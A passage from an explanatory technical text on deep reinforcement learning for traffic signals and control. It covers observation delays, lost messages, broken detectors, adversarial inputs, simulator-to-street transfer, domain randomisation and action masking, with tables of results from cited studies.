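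| Noisy cart-pole | 5 | 26 | 379 | 435 |
| Noisy cart-pole | 25 | 40 | 36 | 60 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5 | 1,319 | 1,083 | 1,354 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 25 | 612 | 450 | 959 |
| Road Runner | 5 | 1,152 | 1,790 | 2,975 |
| Road Runner | 25 | 485 | 668 | 1,056 |

Ignoring a five-step delay made cart-pole almost impossible but did little harm in Ms. Pac-Man. There, the agent that received its recent actions as extra input scored lower than the one that ignored the delay. The extra input contains the missing information, but the network may not learn to use it in the training time available. Delayed-Q had the best score in 39 of 42 tests.

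The Atari results overstate what Delayed-Q could do on a road, because its forward model in those tests was the game emulator. For cart-pole, the agent had to learn its own model, and Derman and colleagues estimate that a better one could have raised the reward in the noisy version by 20% to 30%. Predicting a single future state can also mislead the agent. If a car ahead is equally likely to swerve left or right around an obstacle, the average prediction puts it in the middle, where it will almost certainly not be. In normal operation, Delayed-Q runs the forward model once for every step of delay, which adds a little more delay.

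### Computing the next action while the world moves

A large network can cause much of the delay itself. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, divide the reward that a real-time agent loses into three parts:

total loss = loss from learning + loss from inaction + loss from delay

Inaction is the time when the agent has no new decision ready and the system takes a default action, such as pressing no button. If a game draws a frame every 17 milliseconds and the network needs 100 milliseconds to evaluate a screen, an agent that finishes one evaluation before starting the next can act on only one frame in six.

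Riemer and colleagues instead run several copies of the network with staggered starting times. With six copies, a new evaluation starts and an action is ready on every frame. Staggering removes the inaction, but each action is still based on a screen that is 100 milliseconds old. The agent also cannot use its recent actions to compensate, because the other copies are still choosing them when a new evaluation begins.

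The researchers tested the method with DQN on Game Boy and Atari games that ran at normal speed without pausing. In Tetris, agents with a single copy did no better than random play once the network had a million weights or more. With staggered copies, even a network of about a billion weights scored much higher. The Atari results depended on how predictable the game was. In Krull, agents could beat the human reference score despite a long delay, while the erratic opponent in Boxing made it very hard to match human players.

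The method needs extra hardware. The number of copies grows in proportion to the evaluation time, so a network that takes a second to evaluate would need about 60 copies at 60 frames a second. In these experiments, every copy had its own processor core. A car's computer might have room for several copies, but a battery-powered sensor would not.

Robots can also fill the waiting time by choosing several actions at once. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) studies robots that carry out a sequence of k actions while they compute the next one, which they must start d steps before the current sequence ends. It proves that ordinary Q-learning on the delayed observations leads to a policy whose loss, compared with having no delay, is at most

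ω / (1 − γᵏ⁻ᵈ)

where ω is the loss from making one such decision early. With k = 10 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 15 times ω for a delay of three steps and 50 times ω for a delay of eight. Longer sequences lower this multiplier, but they also commit the robot to actions that it chose before a pedestrian stepped out.

### Delays that vary

Radio messages take varying amounts of time to arrive. A receiver can make the delay constant with a simple method, holding every message until the longest expected delay has passed. If most messages arrive within 40 milliseconds but a few take 120, the agent always acts on data that are 120 milliseconds old, even when the message arrived sooner. A car travelling at 30 m/s moves 3.6 metres in 120 milliseconds, compared with 1.2 metres in 40.

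*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) compared two ways of using messages as they arrive, both built on Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment. One version stacked the late observations as inputs, and its performance fell sharply when delays were longer than in training. The other included the delay in its model. It remained stable under longer delays and did much better under shorter ones, whereas an agent that always waits for the longest delay cannot benefit from shorter ones.

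DQN has had difficulty with random delays. *Tree Search-Based Policy Optimization under Stochastic Execution Delay* (2024) tested agents on 15 Atari games in which each action took effect after a random number of steps. The table shows average scores in two of the games.

| Game | Longest delay | DQN adapted to delay | EfficientZero, delay ignored | EfficientZero adapted to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
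| Asterix | 5 steps | 268 | 507 | 6,536 |
| Asterix | 25 steps | 235 | 233 | 636 |
| Alien | 5 steps | 366 | 348 | 797 |
| Alien | 25 steps | 325 | 258 | 608 |

EfficientZero plans ahead with a learned model, so its lead over DQN reflects both a stronger algorithm and a better treatment of delay. Comparing the two versions of EfficientZero isolates the effect of the delay treatment more closely. The score of 6,536 is also uncertain, with a reported spread of 4,393 either way.

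### Blank screens and lost messages

An observation can also fail to arrive. DQN stacks four frames, which gives it a short memory. If each frame has a 50% chance of being blank, all four are blank one time in 16, and only 69% of stacks contain at least the two visible frames needed to estimate speed. With ten frames, 99% do, but the network has to process 2.5 times as much data.

Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, gave DQN a different kind of memory by replacing its hidden layer with a *recurrent* layer, which passes a set of numbers from one step to the next and can learn what to keep in them. This *recurrent Q-network* sees only one frame at a time. In ten games, they blanked each screen with a probability of one half. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the recurrent network averaged 12.1 and an ordinary DQN averaged −9.9.

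Pong was an exception. The table compares average scores in four other games with their scores when every screen was visible.

| Game | Recurrent, all screens | Recurrent, half blank | DQN, all screens | DQN, half blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 3,269 | 618 | 6,923 | 1,686 |
| Bowling | 62 | 66 | 72 | 57 |
| Frostbite | 2,875 | 414 | 519 | 436 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,048 | 1,739 | 2,363 | 1,824 |

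Blank screens reduced both networks' scores by at least three-quarters in Beam Rider but by less than a quarter in Ms. Pac-Man. Across the ten games, Hausknecht and Stone found no systematic advantage for the recurrent network. But when both networks learned with every screen visible and then played with some blank, the recurrent one kept a larger share of its score.

The recurrent network took longer to train than the four-frame DQN (77 milliseconds per training pass, compared with 14) but less time to choose an action (2.5 milliseconds, compared with 4). After training on Pong with some screens blank, it still scored nearly perfectly when every screen was visible.

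Remembering past observations helps when each observation is incomplete, but it does not replace missing information about pending actions. On Frostbite with delayed actions, Derman and colleagues' recurrent policy did no better than their simpler agents. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, paired each observation with an action as input to a recurrent Q-network and reported that this helped in Atari games with blank screens. More recently, Javed and colleagues, whose joystick robot takes about 165 milliseconds to respond, gave their network a running average of recent actions.

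A connected car also has to decide what to put in place of a lost message. Entering zeros is risky because zero can be a real measurement, such as a car that has stopped. The receiver can instead repeat the last values, or assume that the car ahead has kept its last speed. Suppose the car ahead was travelling at 30 m/s when it sent its last message, 300 milliseconds ago, and has braked at 6 m/s² since then. The table shows the error of each method, with a longer gap in the last row:

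| Method | Position error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last position and speed | 8.7 m | 1.8 m/s |
| Assume constant speed | 0.3 m | 1.8 m/s |
| Assume constant speed, after 2 seconds without a message | 12 m | 12 m/s |

Assuming constant speed works well for a few lost messages but becomes dangerous after that. The observation should therefore include the age of each value, so that the agent can tell a fresh measurement from a guess. The sensor scheduler of Leong and colleagues similarly used the time since each sensor's last successful transmission.

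Long gaps between messages may be more common than you would expect from the average loss rate. If a car sends ten messages a second and loses each one independently with a 10% chance, a run of three or more losses starts about once every two minutes. But cars that use semi-persistent scheduling keep the same radio resource for several messages, so if two cars pick the same one, their messages can collide repeatedly. A simulator that drops messages independently will not prepare an agent for such runs of losses.

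### Broken detectors

A broken detector is harder to deal with than a lost message because it still supplies a plausible value. If a detector on a side street fails and always reports an empty road, a signal agent may never give that street a green light. If it always reports a waiting car, the agent may keep stopping traffic on the main road when the side street is empty.

A detector fault during training can do lasting damage if the reward is calculated from the same detector's readings. Suppose four cars are waiting on the main road and ten on the side street. If the reward is minus the total number of waiting cars, it should be −14, but with a dead side-street detector it is −4. The agent learns that leaving the ten cars there doesn't lower its reward, and the problem doesn't show up in its training score.

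*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a method for rewards corrupted by sensor errors or by an attacker. It uses a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often each true reward appears as each observed one. In a simple case, the true reward is 0 or 1 and the sensor reports the wrong one 20% of the time. The training program can then use

corrected reward = (observed reward − 0.2) / 0.6

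which turns an observed 1 into 1.33 and an observed 0 into −0.33. When the true reward is 1, the average is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, as it should be. The survey reports faster learning and higher rewards on several Atari games. The corrected values vary more than the originals, so if the sensor is in fact working well, the correction only adds noise. It also cannot repair a detector that always gives the same answer, because the observed value then contains no information about the true one.

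A simple protection is to give the side street a green at regular intervals, regardless of its detector's reading. In the earlier example with two cars on the side street, one such turn took 16 seconds, including the signal changes. Repeating it every 90 seconds would take 18% of the main road's time even when nobody was waiting. Comparing detectors takes less green time. If an upstream signal has just released 20 cars towards a lane and the lane's detector registers none, the program can flag a fault and hand over to a fallback controller. This requires working detectors at both places, and it will raise false alarms when cars turn off or park in between.

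### Deliberately false inputs

Some false inputs are intentional. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested how far an attacker could lower the scores of trained Atari agents by slightly altering the screens they received. They used four games and three algorithms: DQN and two policy-gradient methods, TRPO and A3C. In many cases, changing each pixel by no more than a thousandth of the brightness range cut the score by half or more. All three algorithms were vulnerable, but DQN was more vulnerable than the other two, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

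Such small changes can matter because the network adds up so many inputs. A stack of four frames has 28,224 numbers, so changes of a thousandth each can add up to about 28 pixels going from black to white. The attacks also worked, though less well, when the researchers prepared them on a different network from the one they attacked, so keeping the weights secret is only a partial defence.

An ordinary camera's picture, with 256 levels of brightness, cannot represent the smallest changes, which are one thousandth of the range, or about a quarter of one level. An attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the computer after the camera had recorded them. Later studies often allow a change of one full level, or 1/255 of the range, which a digital picture can represent.

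These percentages do not apply directly to traffic signals or radio. A signal controller that observes a dozen queue lengths has far fewer inputs to spread tiny changes across, but one badly false value can still change its decision. FutureLight, the signal controller that uses planned routes, can favour a shorter queue because more cars are due to join it. If those routes are false, it may delay two cars to serve one.

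Vehicle radio has a similar weakness. In the 2018 design by Ye and colleagues, neighbouring links report which sub-bands they have used. A link that reports sub-band 1 while transmitting on sub-band 2 could lead its neighbours to choose sub-band 2, which is busy. Each link also measures interference itself, so it has some means of detecting the contradiction. If links relied only on their own measurements, such false reports could not mislead them, but they would know less about what their neighbours are doing. That loss may be small, since DQN agents in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues did better on the hardest task with only their own measurements.

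### What the defences cost

Training on false inputs has had limited success as a defence. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) tested DQNs trained with half of their frames under attack and found the method mostly ineffective against strong attacks. It proposes SA-DQN, which adds a penalty during training whenever a small change to the input could change the chosen action.

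SA-DQN did much better under attack in most of the four Atari games tested. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) reports that in Bank Heist it averaged 1,237 points without an attack and between 1,233 and 1,237 under six kinds of attack that changed pixels by at most one brightness level. It was possible to prove that no change of this size would alter the agent's action for more than 98% of screens in Bank Heist, but only about 47% in Road Runner. The tests also limited the agent to six actions in these games instead of the full 18, which makes the task easier.

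A defence of this kind has to balance two goals:

training loss = normal loss + λ × robustness loss

With λ at zero, the agent trains as usual. A high λ makes its actions steadier, but it may fail to react to small differences that matter, such as a car ahead that has just begun to brake. Designers usually choose λ by training the agent many times with different values. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead adjust λ during training. Their program raises λ while the policy's estimated worst-case performance is below a required level and lowers it once the policy meets that level. They tested this on continuous control tasks with policy-gradient methods, not on DQN. The main alternative, training against an attacker that also learns, avoids the penalty but needs extra practice runs.

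Researchers disagree about whether robustness has to reduce normal performance. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, acknowledge that earlier defences sometimes reduced it, but argue that this is avoidable. They prove that when the false observation and the true state have the same best action, the best policy for normal conditions is also the best under attack. The remaining problem is that the network has not learned that policy accurately enough. Ordinary DQN training reduces the average error, which can leave large errors at a few inputs, so their version, CAR-DQN, concentrates on the largest errors.

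The condition is reasonable for a barely visible change to a game screen. It would also hold when a detector reports 13 cars in a queue of 12, if the signal should turn green in either case. It fails when a detector reports that a lane with 12 cars is empty, because the best action for an empty lane is different. Without other evidence, a policy cannot respond correctly to both an empty lane and an occupied lane reported as empty, however it was trained.

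Additional sensors can supply that evidence. With three independent measurements of the same queue, the median is still reasonable even if one measurement is completely wrong, but the city has to buy and maintain three detectors instead of one. Averaging several readings from a single detector is cheaper and smooths out brief errors, but it makes the data older. An average of five speed readings taken 100 milliseconds apart describes the traffic 200 milliseconds ago, and a car at 30 m/s travels 6 metres in that time.

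## Differences between training and real conditions

A policy can fail even when every observation is accurate and on time, because traffic may behave differently from the traffic it was trained on. Researchers call a difference between training conditions and conditions in use *distribution shift*. Most of the policies described so far were trained in simulators, so they would face such a shift as soon as they were used on a real street.

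Simulators are hard to avoid because learning requires exploration. A new DQN chooses every action at random. At a junction with four phases, a random choice would change the phase three times out of four, so drivers would face yellow and red lights much of the time. Even with ε down to 0.1, a controller that decides every ten seconds would make 864 random choices a day. Training also requires many hours of traffic. Kwesiga and colleagues trained their PPO signal agent for 5,000 simulated hours, or nearly seven months, although it improved little after the first 500 to 1,250. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) gives cost and the danger of exploratory actions as the reasons for training in simulators first.

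*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) points out that simulated motors, contacts and delays differ from real ones, and that simulated images differ from real camera images.

### A robot that learned on the real machine

Javed and colleagues showed that even a small change in conditions can hurt an agent's performance. In their system, Physical Atari, a small computer displays a game on a five-inch screen, a camera films the screen, and three motors move an ordinary joystick. Coded markers beside the picture convey the reward. The game keeps running while the agent chooses its next move. The agent loses only points when it makes a mistake, so it can explore on the real machine and doesn't need to train in an emulator first.

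The algorithm keeps experience replay, a target network and epsilon-greedy exploration from the 2015 DQN, but its network takes recent actions as an input and outputs a single value instead of one for each action. Its targets add up 12 frames of observed rewards before relying on an estimate. A quarter of each minibatch consists of the newest transitions, and the rest is drawn at random from memory.

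The system takes about 165 milliseconds to display a frame, film it, process the picture and move the joystick. The game advances ten frames in that time. This does not include the time a neural network needs to choose an action.

The agent learned six games, with four or five runs per game of about five and a half hours each. The runs totalled nearly 145 hours, and nobody had to intervene. Javed and colleagues then let agents learn for six hours and tested the resulting policies on the robot they had learned on and on a second robot of identical design with its own joystick. All six policies did worse on the second robot, especially in games that need precise timing. In Pong, the policy moved the paddle towards the ball but kept missing it narrowly.

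In two of the games, Kangaroo and Pong, the researchers let the agent keep learning after the swap, and its performance improved, but they made only two or three such runs per game. They did not test a policy trained in an emulator, and they expect such a policy could face larger differences than those between two copies of one robot. Two road junctions built from the same plan would also differ more than these robots did, if only because different people drive through them.

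### New demand at a simulated junction

Kwesiga and colleagues tested a change in where drivers are going, which every city experiences. Their agent's 11% to 32% reduction in delay against actuated control was measured on a demand pattern, A, that it had trained on. They trained one agent on pattern A alone and another on patterns A, B and C, then tested both on three new patterns. They rated how different the patterns were on a scale where 0 means identical.

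| Test pattern | Distance from A | Distance from nearest of A, B and C | Agent trained on A | Agent trained on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | Beat actuated control on all eight movements | Beat actuated control on all eight movements |
| E | 0.216 | 0.205 | Beat it on most movements | Beat it on most movements |
| F | 0.455 | 0.347 | Results varied between movements | Did better than the first agent on the busier movements |
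| D | 0.603 | 0.349 | Lost to it on eastbound through and left-turn traffic | Beat it on most movements |

The researchers optimised the actuated signals again for each test pattern, so they were comparing the agents with a controller tuned to the new demand, which makes the second agent's results more impressive. Despite its broader training, the second agent performed about as well as the first on pattern A, though it took about 1,250 simulated hours to settle instead of 500.

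Even after varied training, the second agent caused slightly more delay than actuated control on pattern D for two left turns with only 60 cars an hour each. Its reward adds up delay over the whole junction, so one car a minute has little effect on it, as with the two cars waiting on a side street.

Pattern D was 0.603 away from anything the first agent had trained on, but only 0.349 from the second agent's nearest training pattern. The experiment therefore shows that training on varied traffic patterns helps by bringing new conditions closer to familiar ones. It does not show how the second agent would cope with demand 0.6 away from all three of its patterns, such as the traffic after a bridge closes.

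### How much traffic a controller can carry

Average delay becomes a poor measure when demand exceeds what a signal can serve, because the queues keep growing as long as the simulation runs. In *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026), Song, Eder and colleagues therefore compared controllers by their *capacity region*, the set of traffic demands at which queues stay stable.

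This region depends on the controller as well as the road, because changing phase more often leaves less green time. In the simulation, controllers decide every 17 seconds, and each phase change takes two seconds of amber. If a lane releases 1,800 cars an hour while it has green, a controller that changes phase at every decision gives each road 15 seconds of green in every 34, enough for 794 cars an hour per lane. One that changes at every second decision gives each road 32 seconds in every 68, enough for 847. If 820 cars an hour arrive on each lane, each lane's queue grows by 26 cars an hour under the first controller and stays stable under the second.

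Song and colleagues trained PPO agents on a corridor of three junctions, always with 700 vehicles an hour from each direction, which was close to the most that max-pressure control could handle. When they then varied the demand, all three designs (one central agent and two kinds of separate agents) stayed stable over a substantially larger range than max-pressure did.

This seems to conflict with the failure of Kwesiga and colleagues' first agent, which had also trained on a single pattern. But the corridor was a much easier test, with one lane each way, no turning traffic and only two phases per signal. Training near the limit may also have given the agents experience with both long and short queues. The comparison with max-pressure also needs care, because the proof of that rule's stability applies to an idealised network, whereas here the rule lost time with every change and could decide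 only every 17 seconds.

One design used the same policy at all three junctions, so the researchers could copy it to a corridor of 13 without retraining. With junctions 700 metres apart, about 57% of eastbound cars drove through all 13 without stopping. About 93% drove through a single junction without stopping, so if the 13 junctions were independent, 0.93¹³, or 39%, would drive through them all without stopping. The policy therefore produced some coordination on a road it had not trained on, although the signals did not communicate.

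### Four mismatches between simulators

Al Rafi and colleagues tested hidden objectives with their benchmark Sim2Signal, which they designed to separate possible causes of failure. Agents train in the simulator CityFlow and are tested in a second simulator, SUMO, which represents real streets. The researchers change one thing at a time in SUMO: what the agent observes, how signals carry out its actions, how vehicles move, or the objective it is judged on. Without these changes, average travel times in the two simulators differed by at most about 19 seconds, so larger losses come mainly from the changes.

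The table gives average travel times for a DQN in four cases, chosen to show how far the effects can differ.

| Network | Change | Before | After | With a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One junction, Bullhead City | Detection limited to the last 100 metres | 127 s | 2,333 s | 127 s |
| 16 junctions, Tempe | Signals respond 20 seconds late | 82 s | 554 s | 96 s |
| One junction, Tempe | Signal rules forbid about 43% of phase changes | 151 s | 1,007 s | 165 s |
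| One junction, Cologne | Small random errors in vehicle counts | 55 s | 56 s | 54 s |

In Bullhead City, the average trip time rose from two minutes to almost 40. This is probably because about 14 queuing cars fill the 100 metres that the detectors cover, so a longer queue looks the same as one of 14. Max-pressure control, which involves no training, kept the average at 123 seconds with the same detectors. With late signals, however, its average in Tempe rose to 582 seconds.

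Late signals did the most damage overall but were also the most fixable problem. Delayed-Q, the remedy in the table, predicts the traffic at the moment its action will take effect. For shorter detection and counting errors, the remedy is a network that estimates the true counts from the faulty ones. Methods like these, which estimate what has changed, generally did better than methods that try to make the policy insensitive to change.

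No remedy for faulty observations, different vehicle behaviour or a different objective worked on every network and setting. Some of the worst results came when detectors failed completely. Even the best remedy could then leave traffic slower than no remedy. Such failures are common. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which a quarter supplied no data and the rest missed 29% of their measurements on average.

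These results come from one training run per case. The comparison also slightly favors the remedies, because the researchers averaged each remedy's five best checks but reported only a single check for the unmodified policy. SUMO is itself a simulator, so Sim2Signal can only include mismatches that its designers thought of.

### Real signal hardware and simulated cars

Engineers can remove one source of mismatch before a street trial by connecting the real signal controller to a traffic simulator, which is called *hardware-in-the-loop* testing. Oregon's *HILS Instruction Manual* recommends it for finding costly errors in the laboratory before engineers use new timings on the street.

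Learned policies are awkward to test this way because they send a new command every few seconds, whereas commercial controllers are designed to take a timing plan. Zhang, Zachár and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation*, built a program that translates between the two. It checks that the requested phases do not conflict, sends the command and monitors the signals until the change is complete, discarding any further commands in the meantime. If the change takes too long or the controller stops responding, the program sends no more commands until another program or a person restarts it.

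A policy trained in an ordinary simulator may never have had a command discarded. The test can reveal such problems. The translation adds only about a millisecond. Zhang and colleagues tested the commands, timing and error handling, not whether a learned policy reduces delay. The cars are still simulated, so the set-up cannot reveal errors in how the simulator models drivers.

Driving researchers use small model vehicles as a similar intermediate step. *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (2026) describes them as a cheap way to add the uncertainties of physical systems, though they have limits as a substitute for full-size cars.

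### Training in many versions of the simulator

If nobody knows exactly how the street will differ, a designer can vary the simulator and hope that the street falls within the range. This is *domain randomisation*. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomisation, which changes such things as lighting and textures, from dynamics randomisation, which changes physical properties such as mass and friction. The procedure is short:

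1. The designer chooses which properties to vary, and how widely.
2. At the start of each episode, the program draws a value for every property.
3. The agent plays the episode without receiving these values, and training updates its weights as usual.
4. After many episodes, the designer fixes the weights and tests the policy under conditions it has not met.

If ξ stands for one set of drawn values and J(π, ξ) for the total reward of policy π in that version of the simulator, training looks for the policy with the highest

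average of J(π, ξ) over all versions ξ

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, randomised the share of drivers who turn at each junction. If r is the usual share for a movement and e is a random number, the new share is

r × (1 + e) / (sum of r × (1 + e) over all movements)

Suppose 70% of drivers normally go straight, 20% turn right and 10% turn left, and the random numbers are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying each share by one plus its random number gives 0.84, 0.18 and 0.13. Dividing these by their sum, 1.15, gives new shares of 73%, 16% and 11%. Huang and colleagues did not vary the total traffic volume because heavier traffic lowers the reward however good the policy is, which can mislead training.

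Their simulation reproduced five junctions on a road in Taoyuan, Taiwan. The agents used MAPPO and trained only on morning traffic of about 4,800 vehicles an hour. The researchers then also tested them on evening traffic of about 1,800. These are the average travel times for agents that observed their own junction and its neighbours:

| Controller | Morning peak | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 383.9 s | 129.2 s |
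| Max-pressure | 265.8 s | 126.6 s |
| MAPPO, constant turning shares | 249.5 s | 130.3 s |
| MAPPO, random turning shares | 230.6 s | 124.4 s |

With constant shares, the learned policy beat both simple controllers in the traffic it had trained on but lost to both in the evening. Huang and colleagues think such agents memorise a timing schedule and respond too little to the queues. Randomisation restored the policy's lead, although its margin over max-pressure was less than 2%. Randomisation also raised the average morning wait from 215 to 231 seconds.

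The evening flow on this road is more than 60% below the morning peak. Many robustness tests cover smaller changes. In *Robust Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Regional Traffic Signal Control Under Demand Fluctuations*, Li, Niu and Yu (2025) trained an agent on fixed demand and report that it still shortened queues when demand fluctuated by 10%, 20% and 30%. They plan to include random demand in future training.

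Randomising training conditions has worked on physical machines. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training policies for racing drones with thrust and drag varied by 10% either way, mass varied by 5%, and a delay of up to 40 milliseconds added. The policies then flew real drones without further training. These narrow ranges were enough because the developers already had an accurate model of the drone, whereas few cities have an equally accurate model of their drivers.

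Sim2Signal shows that widening the range of training conditions has a drawback. Al Rafi and colleagues trained DQNs with random counting errors, failed detectors and short detection zones together, then tested them with counting errors alone. The test errors had a standard deviation of 5, within the training range.

| Network | No errors | Errors, ordinary training | Errors, randomised training | Errors, max-pressure |
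|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead City, one junction | 127 s | 1,107 s | 142 s | 130 s |
| Cologne, one junction | 55 s | 56 s | 56 s | 68 s |
| Ingolstadt, one junction | 36 s | 40 s | 95 s | 46 s |
| Hangzhou, 16 junctions | 359 s | 511 s | 706 s | 378 s |

Randomised training corrected the traffic signal's poor performance in Bullhead City but more than doubled travel times in Ingolstadt, where there had been almost nothing to correct. Han and Feng warn that very aggressive randomisation can also make training unstable. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes a more gradual approach, used for a robot hand that handled a Rubik's Cube, in which the program widens the ranges of the randomised settings as the policy improves.

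A training range can include conditions that the agent rarely meets. In another Sim2Signal test, the program drew vehicles' acceleration and braking from bell curves centred on 2.63 and 3.70 m/s². The snow setting used 0.5 and 1.5 m/s². Both values were within the training range, but only about one episode in 215 would have had acceleration and braking that weak. The agent trained for 300 episodes, so it would have had one or two hours of practice in snow.

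More training also cannot eliminate the loss that occurs when an agent cannot distinguish conditions that call for different actions. Suppose a long green light is worth 4 points more than a short one in summer and 4 points less in snow, but the agent's observation is the same in both. If it chooses the long green with probability p, it loses an average of 4 × (1 − p) points in summer and 4 × p in snow. At least one of these losses is 2 or more for any p. Han and Feng prove more generally that if the two actions differ in value by δ in each direction, any policy that cannot distinguish the conditions loses at least δ/2 in one of them. Training for the worst version of the simulator instead of the average does not avoid this problem and can make a policy too cautious in other conditions.

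### Learning from recordings

Data recorded on real streets include the behavior of real drivers and the faults of real detectors. In the robotics method that Javed and colleagues describe, people operate the robot, a program records what happens, and an *offline* reinforcement learning algorithm trains on the recordings without new trials. For a traffic signal, the existing controller could supply the recordings. DQN seems well suited to this because it is off-policy and already learns from stored transitions.

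An offline agent learns from recordings, which only contain the results of actions someone took. Suppose a signal has always given a certain queue a short green, with a true value of −10. Nobody has tried a long green, but the neural network estimates its value at −2. DQN uses the higher value, so if the reward for the previous step was −1 and γ is 0.99, the target for that step is −1 + 0.99 × (−2) = −2.98, when the recorded behaviour supports only −10.9. An agent controlling the real signal would soon try the long green and correct the estimate if it was wrong, but an offline agent can't, so DQN's tendency to overestimate values goes uncorrected.

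A designer can restrict the policy to actions that are common in the recordings, but then it cannot improve much on the controller that made them. Traffic signals that follow preset plans would leave the same kind of gaps in their records as the old controllers did in the cooling trials of Luo and colleagues. Recordings also become outdated when demand changes, for example after a new shopping centre opens.

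### Learning after deployment

Some methods use a limited amount of real experience to correct the simulator, then train the policy again. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes one of them, *SimOpt*, which changes the simulator's settings until simulated movements match real ones. Another, *grounded action transformation*, changes the agent's actions inside the simulator and leaves the settings as they are. If a ten-second green light lets five cars through in the simulator but only three on an icy street, this method might shorten the simulated green light until it also lets three through.

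Grounded action transformation and its newer versions need experience from real conditions. In Sim2Signal, they could use 100 hours of traffic from an environment that stood in for real streets, while a partly trained policy controlled the signals. When vehicles behaved differently there than in the training simulator, the basic method recovered almost none of the lost performance. Newer versions did about as well as randomisation, which needed no trials in the stand-in environment.

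Han and Feng propose a policy that adapts during use. It trains in many versions of a simulator, alongside a second network that condenses recent transitions into a few numbers describing the current conditions. The policy receives these numbers with its observation, so it can act differently in summer and in snow. It also estimates the full range of possible costs, not only the average. At first it acts cautiously, as if costs will be high, and it takes more risk as its estimate of the conditions becomes more accurate. Han and Feng prove that this is safe under the assumptions of their model. The simulator versions must still vary enough in training for the second network to recognise conditions on real streets.

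The most direct method is to keep updating the policy's weights, as the Physical Atari agent did on its second robot. On a road, this would mean trying random actions in real traffic, which simulators were meant to avoid. The Physical Atari agent takes a random action about once in 64 decisions. At that rate, a traffic signal that decides every ten seconds would take about 135 random actions a day. The signal would also need a reward measured on the street, which would be less exact than a simulator's, and a faulty detector could corrupt it.

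A traffic signal that keeps training after deployment could also forget what it learned in winter. If it makes one decision every ten seconds, a replay memory of a million transitions holds about 116 days of decisions, so the transitions recorded in January's snow would be gone by June.

Continued learning also weakens the evidence from earlier safety tests, because the tested policy is no longer in control. If engineers run a policy for 3,000 hours (about four months) without a dangerous failure, they can be 95% confident that the rate of such failures is below one in 1,000 hours, assuming failures occur independently and at a steady rate. This conclusion applies only to the weights they tested. The Physical Atari agent updates its weights every four frames, or 27,000 times an hour. Most of these updates change very little, but even a tiny change can make the agent choose a different action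 when two actions have nearly equal estimated values.

An operator could keep the tested policy in control while a copy learns from the same traffic, then test the copy before it takes over. The copy would have the weakness of all offline learning, since it would get no data on the results of its own choices. If each test takes four months, the signal could adapt at most three times a year, which is too slow for changes in the weather but perhaps fast enough for the added traffic from a new housing estate.

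## Safety rules around a learned controller

Months of trouble-free testing make a dangerous failure less likely but do not rule it out. Designers can also put rules outside the neural network or try to prove how the network will behave. Each of these safeguards depends on its own assumptions.

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Action mask | The policy never selects a forbidden action | The designer listed every forbidden action |
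| Shield | The system never breaks a written rule | The real surroundings behave within the limits of a model |
| Fallback controller | A simple, proven controller prevents harm | It takes over in time |
| Constrained learning | The average cost stays within a limit | Training succeeds, and real conditions match it |
| Conflict monitor | Conflicting green lights end normal signal operation | The monitor's wiring and settings are correct |
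| Formal verification | The network has a stated property for every input in a range | The weights do not change after the proof |

### Removing actions before the policy chooses

*Action masking* removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. *Integrating Transit Signal Priority into Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control* (2024) describes a mask for Double DQN agents at two simulated junctions with four phases each. At every step, the program works out which phases the timing rules allow and replaces the Q-values of the others with large negative numbers.

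Suppose the minimum green is seven seconds and north–south through traffic has had green for four. With invented Q-values, the mask works like this:

| Phase | Q-value | Allowed now? | Q-value after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| North–south through (current) | −42 | Yes | −42 |
| North–south left | −38 | No | −1 billion |
| East–west through | −35 | No | −1 billion |
| East–west left | −51 | No | −1 billion |

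The agent would switch to east–west through traffic, but the mask makes it hold the current green for three more seconds. After that, it can choose any phase that the other rules allow. When the current phase reaches its maximum green time, the mask removes it from the list. In *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (2026), the mask also blocks further changes during yellow, so the agent cannot interrupt a switch.

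The number that replaces a forbidden phase's Q-value has to be lower than any real Q-value. The 2024 design penalises the agent by 9,999 whenever a side-street queue is too long. With its discount factor of 0.99, that penalty at every step would add up to almost −1,000,000. If the replacement were −100,000, a forbidden phase could then score higher than a legal one.

The mask should also apply to the training targets. If the last reward was −3 and the next state is the one in the table, the target should be −3 + 0.99 × (−42) = −44.58. A program that takes the maximum over all four phases would use the forbidden phase's −35 instead and get −37.65. The agent can never try that phase in that state, so its experience would never correct the error.

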